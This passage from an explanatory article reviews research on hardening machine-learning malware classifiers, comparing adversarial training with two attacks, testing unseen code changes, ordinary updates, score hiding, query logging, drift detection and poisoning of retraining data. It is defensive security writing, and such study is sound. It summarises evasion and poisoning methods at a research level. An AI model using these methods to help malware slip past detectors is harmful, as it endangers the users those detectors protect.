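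For comparison, they hardened the same classifiers with APG, an attack based on Pierazzi and colleagues' work that always picks the change with the greatest effect on the score. Both attacks used the same list of changes and had full access to the model. They then ran both attacks on both sets of hardened classifiers, using malware from the two years after the training period. The table gives the attack success rates for four of the seven classifiers and the average for all seven. DeepDrebin and HCC are neural networks.

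| Classifier | Trained on REPLICANT, attacked by REPLICANT | Trained on REPLICANT, attacked by APG | Trained on APG, attacked by REPLICANT | Trained on APG, attacked by APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 9.8% | 10.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 3.7% | 77.4% | 7.8% |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
| HCC | 18.2% | 51.2% | 25.7% | 46.6% |
| Average of seven | 9.9% | 16.3% | 62.4% | 35.6% |

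Training on REPLICANT's samples kept the average success rate of each attack below 17%. The classifiers trained on APG's samples were more than five times as vulnerable to REPLICANT, the stronger attack. For example, training the random forest on APG's samples stopped most APG attacks, but REPLICANT still succeeded 77% of the time.

The results behind these averages differ widely between classifiers. Training with APG did not protect the linear SVM, even against APG. For the two neural networks in the table, the choice of training attack mattered much less, and APG still evaded HCC about half the time after either kind of training.

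McFadden and colleagues attribute the result to the variety of REPLICANT's samples. A partly trained agent tries many combinations of changes, whereas APG keeps reusing a small group of effective ones. The two methods may also have produced different numbers of samples, which is another possible explanation.

This test is easier in one respect than the comparison of PGD with MalGuise, because REPLICANT and APG select from the same list of changes, although they select differently. The attacks in the Rubik experiments did not share a list.

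In the first month, adversarial training lowered the average F1 score from 80.4% to 74.8% with REPLICANT and to 77.3% with APG. Over three years, however, the hardened classifiers did slightly better than the originals, averaging 29.5% and 27.8% respectively, compared with 26.7%. Training on altered samples may have helped them recognise some later malware, but the gain is far too small for it to replace updates with new data.

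### When attackers gain new changes

To test how hardening copes with unfamiliar changes, McFadden and colleagues repeated it using only half of the list. They first attacked the classifiers with that same half, then added another 10% of the full list at a time until the attackers could use all of it.

REPLICANT evaded the classifiers trained on its own samples 8.7% of the time when limited to the half of the list used in training, and 91.3% of the time with the full list. Against the APG-trained classifiers, its success rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%. Training on REPLICANT's samples remained more effective at every stage, but its advantage shrank from about 41 percentage points to about 5.

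The extra changes only added more benign code of the same general kind, yet they undid most of the gain from 15 rounds. These classifiers had apparently learned to resist particular additions much more than added benign code in general.

This result makes updating the list of permitted changes, the second step of the release cycle, as important as the search. If the list stays the same, further rounds may only improve protection against changes that the classifier already resists. A defender can check for this before a release by leaving some permitted changes out of training and letting the test attack use them. If the attack then succeeds much more often, that would show that the classifier's apparent robustness depends on attackers using the defender's list.

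Attackers can take code from any benign app, including apps published after the update, so a larger list is only a partial solution. The held-out test at least lets the defender estimate how much protection will remain when attackers use code that isn't on the list.

### Ordinary updates can erode robustness

A vendor may want to update its model often with ordinary malware and only occasionally run adversarial rounds, which take more computation. McFadden and colleagues tested whether a model stays robust on this schedule.

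The experiment used active learning, in which the defender labels only the new samples expected to help the classifier most. Every month, the classifier was updated with the 400 apps it was least certain about. A variant, robust active learning, also runs one REPLICANT round on that month's malware and adds the evasive samples to the update. The table gives averages over three years.

| Method | F1 score | Success of white-box attack | Success of label-only attack |
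|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening, no updates | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning only | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardening only | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardening, then active learning | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Hardening, then robust active learning | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary updates restored much of the F1 score but did little to stop the attacks. On hardened classifiers, they raised white-box attack success from 0.1% to 19.4%. Including new adversarial samples each month kept the F1 score within a point of what ordinary active learning achieved and held attack success below 1%. The F1 score was still near 50%, so drift remained a serious problem for every method.

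The attack success rates in this experiment are probably much too low, because the researchers trained the agents at the start of the three years and did not retrain them after the updates. In the earlier test, where the agent could attack the hardened classifiers directly, it succeeded 9.9% of the time. Here, attacks on hardened classifiers without updates succeeded only 0.1% of the time. The two tests cover different periods, but the gap suggests that testing with a fixed attacker, like testing with replayed samples, greatly understates the risk.

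The evidence that ordinary updates reduce robustness is more convincing, since even an outdated attacker became much more successful. The 0.6% for robust active learning shows that the old weaknesses stayed fixed. Someone would have to train new agents against the updated classifiers to find out whether other weaknesses had appeared.

Defenders should also include adversarial samples in ordinary updates, even if they have time for only one round. At a minimum, they can rerun an attack after each ordinary update and start a full hardening round if the attack's success rate has risen.

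### Measures that accompany retraining

Besides retraining, Trend Micro recommended hiding the classifier's score and making the system harder to probe. These measures can slow attackers between releases, but recent attacks can work around both.

McFadden and colleagues tested how well hiding the classifier's score protects seven Android classifiers that had not been hardened. Their agent practised on a substitute model trained on separate data, then received only labels from the real target. Across 1,764 combinations of substitute and target, the agent evaded detection for 78.8% of the malware within 20 submissions per file. Random changes evaded detection for 59.4% under the same conditions.

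Attacks that used only the classifier's labels had already worked on PDF classifiers in Dang and colleagues' study and on Windows classifiers with GAMMA. Hiding scores takes a vendor little effort and denies attackers some useful information, but it doesn't make up for a model that is easy to evade. None of these tests shows how much hiding scores helps once the model has been hardened.

Query logging records the files that users submit. A sudden series of similar files may mean that someone is adjusting one program until the classifier misses it. The defender could then limit further submissions or respond differently to them. MalProtect, which McFadden and colleagues mention among related work, is a defence that takes earlier queries into account.

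An attack is harder to notice when it needs fewer submissions. McFadden and colleagues' agent needed an average of 7.4 per file, or 3.6 when the substitute had the same design and features as the target. Of the samples that had already evaded a substitute, 43.3% passed the target without further changes, so the log would contain only one submission for each of them. If attackers test files against a copy of the classifier on their own computers, the vendor receives no log of those tests.

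Logs may be more valuable as a source of training data. If a suspicious series ends with a file the classifier passed, an analyst can examine the file and, if it is malicious, add it to the next round. The file may contain a kind of change missing from the defender's list, which is the weakness the split-list experiment exposed.

Other detection layers can catch malware that the classifier misses. Many products combine machine learning with signatures, which are rules that recognise known malware. *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers typically build the two parts in isolation and so miss opportunities to strengthen them against adversarial programs. If an update causes the classifier to miss specific malware files it used to detect, signatures could cover those files while the defender repairs the model,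 although a modified version of a file might no longer match its signature.

Another option is to run several classifiers with different training. Li and colleagues propose combining one hardened against PGD with one hardened against MalGuise and flagging a file if either classifier flags it. An attacker would then have to evade both. They have not tested this and warn that it may affect false positives. If each classifier has an FPR of 0.1% and they flag different benign files, the combination has an FPR of 0.2%. To stay at 0.1%, the defender would have to raise the thresholds, and the classifiers would miss more malware.

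A layered system also needs to be tested against an attacker who knows about every layer, because PAD-SMA's tampering check gave little protection once attackers took it into account.

Human inspection can also be a layer of defense if a drift detector, which looks for files unlike those in the training data, chooses the files to inspect. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot) studies a system in which analysts inspect the most unusual files each month, usually 500 in the experiments. To evade this system, malware has to fool the classifier and also stay out of that group.

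Making larger changes to a malware file can reduce an attacker's chance of success when a drift detector is in use. One such detector, CADE, measures how far a file lies from the centre of each class. The classifier labelled heavily altered malware as benign, but the files were also unlike ordinary benign software, so CADE selected more of them for inspection and the overall attack success rate fell. Another detector, Transcendent, did not provide the same protection because the version tested measured a file's distance from a decision boundary, so a file far into the benign side could appear typical.

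The number of files analysts can inspect limits this approach. Inspecting 500 of the 6,212 files in the Windows test month would cover about 8% of them. A vendor that receives hundreds of thousands of files could inspect only a tiny fraction by hand.

An attacker can plant some of the files that a defender collects for retraining. Yang and colleagues consider an attacker who uploads harmless programs containing a chosen pattern to a public file-sharing service for security researchers. The defender correctly labels these programs as benign and trains on them, so the classifier learns to associate the pattern with benign software. The attacker then puts the same pattern into malware. Checking the labels doesn't prevent this attack, which is called poisoning, because the labels are correct.

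In the experiments, adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less successful against the combined classifier and drift detector. The drift detector learned to place files with the pattern away from ordinary benign software, which made the malware more likely to reach an analyst. A defender can't rely on this effect because it depends on the detector's design and the data. Before adding new benign files, the defender can look for patterns shared by an unusual number of uploads from one source, then test whether adding those patterns to known malware lowers the score the candidate model gives it.
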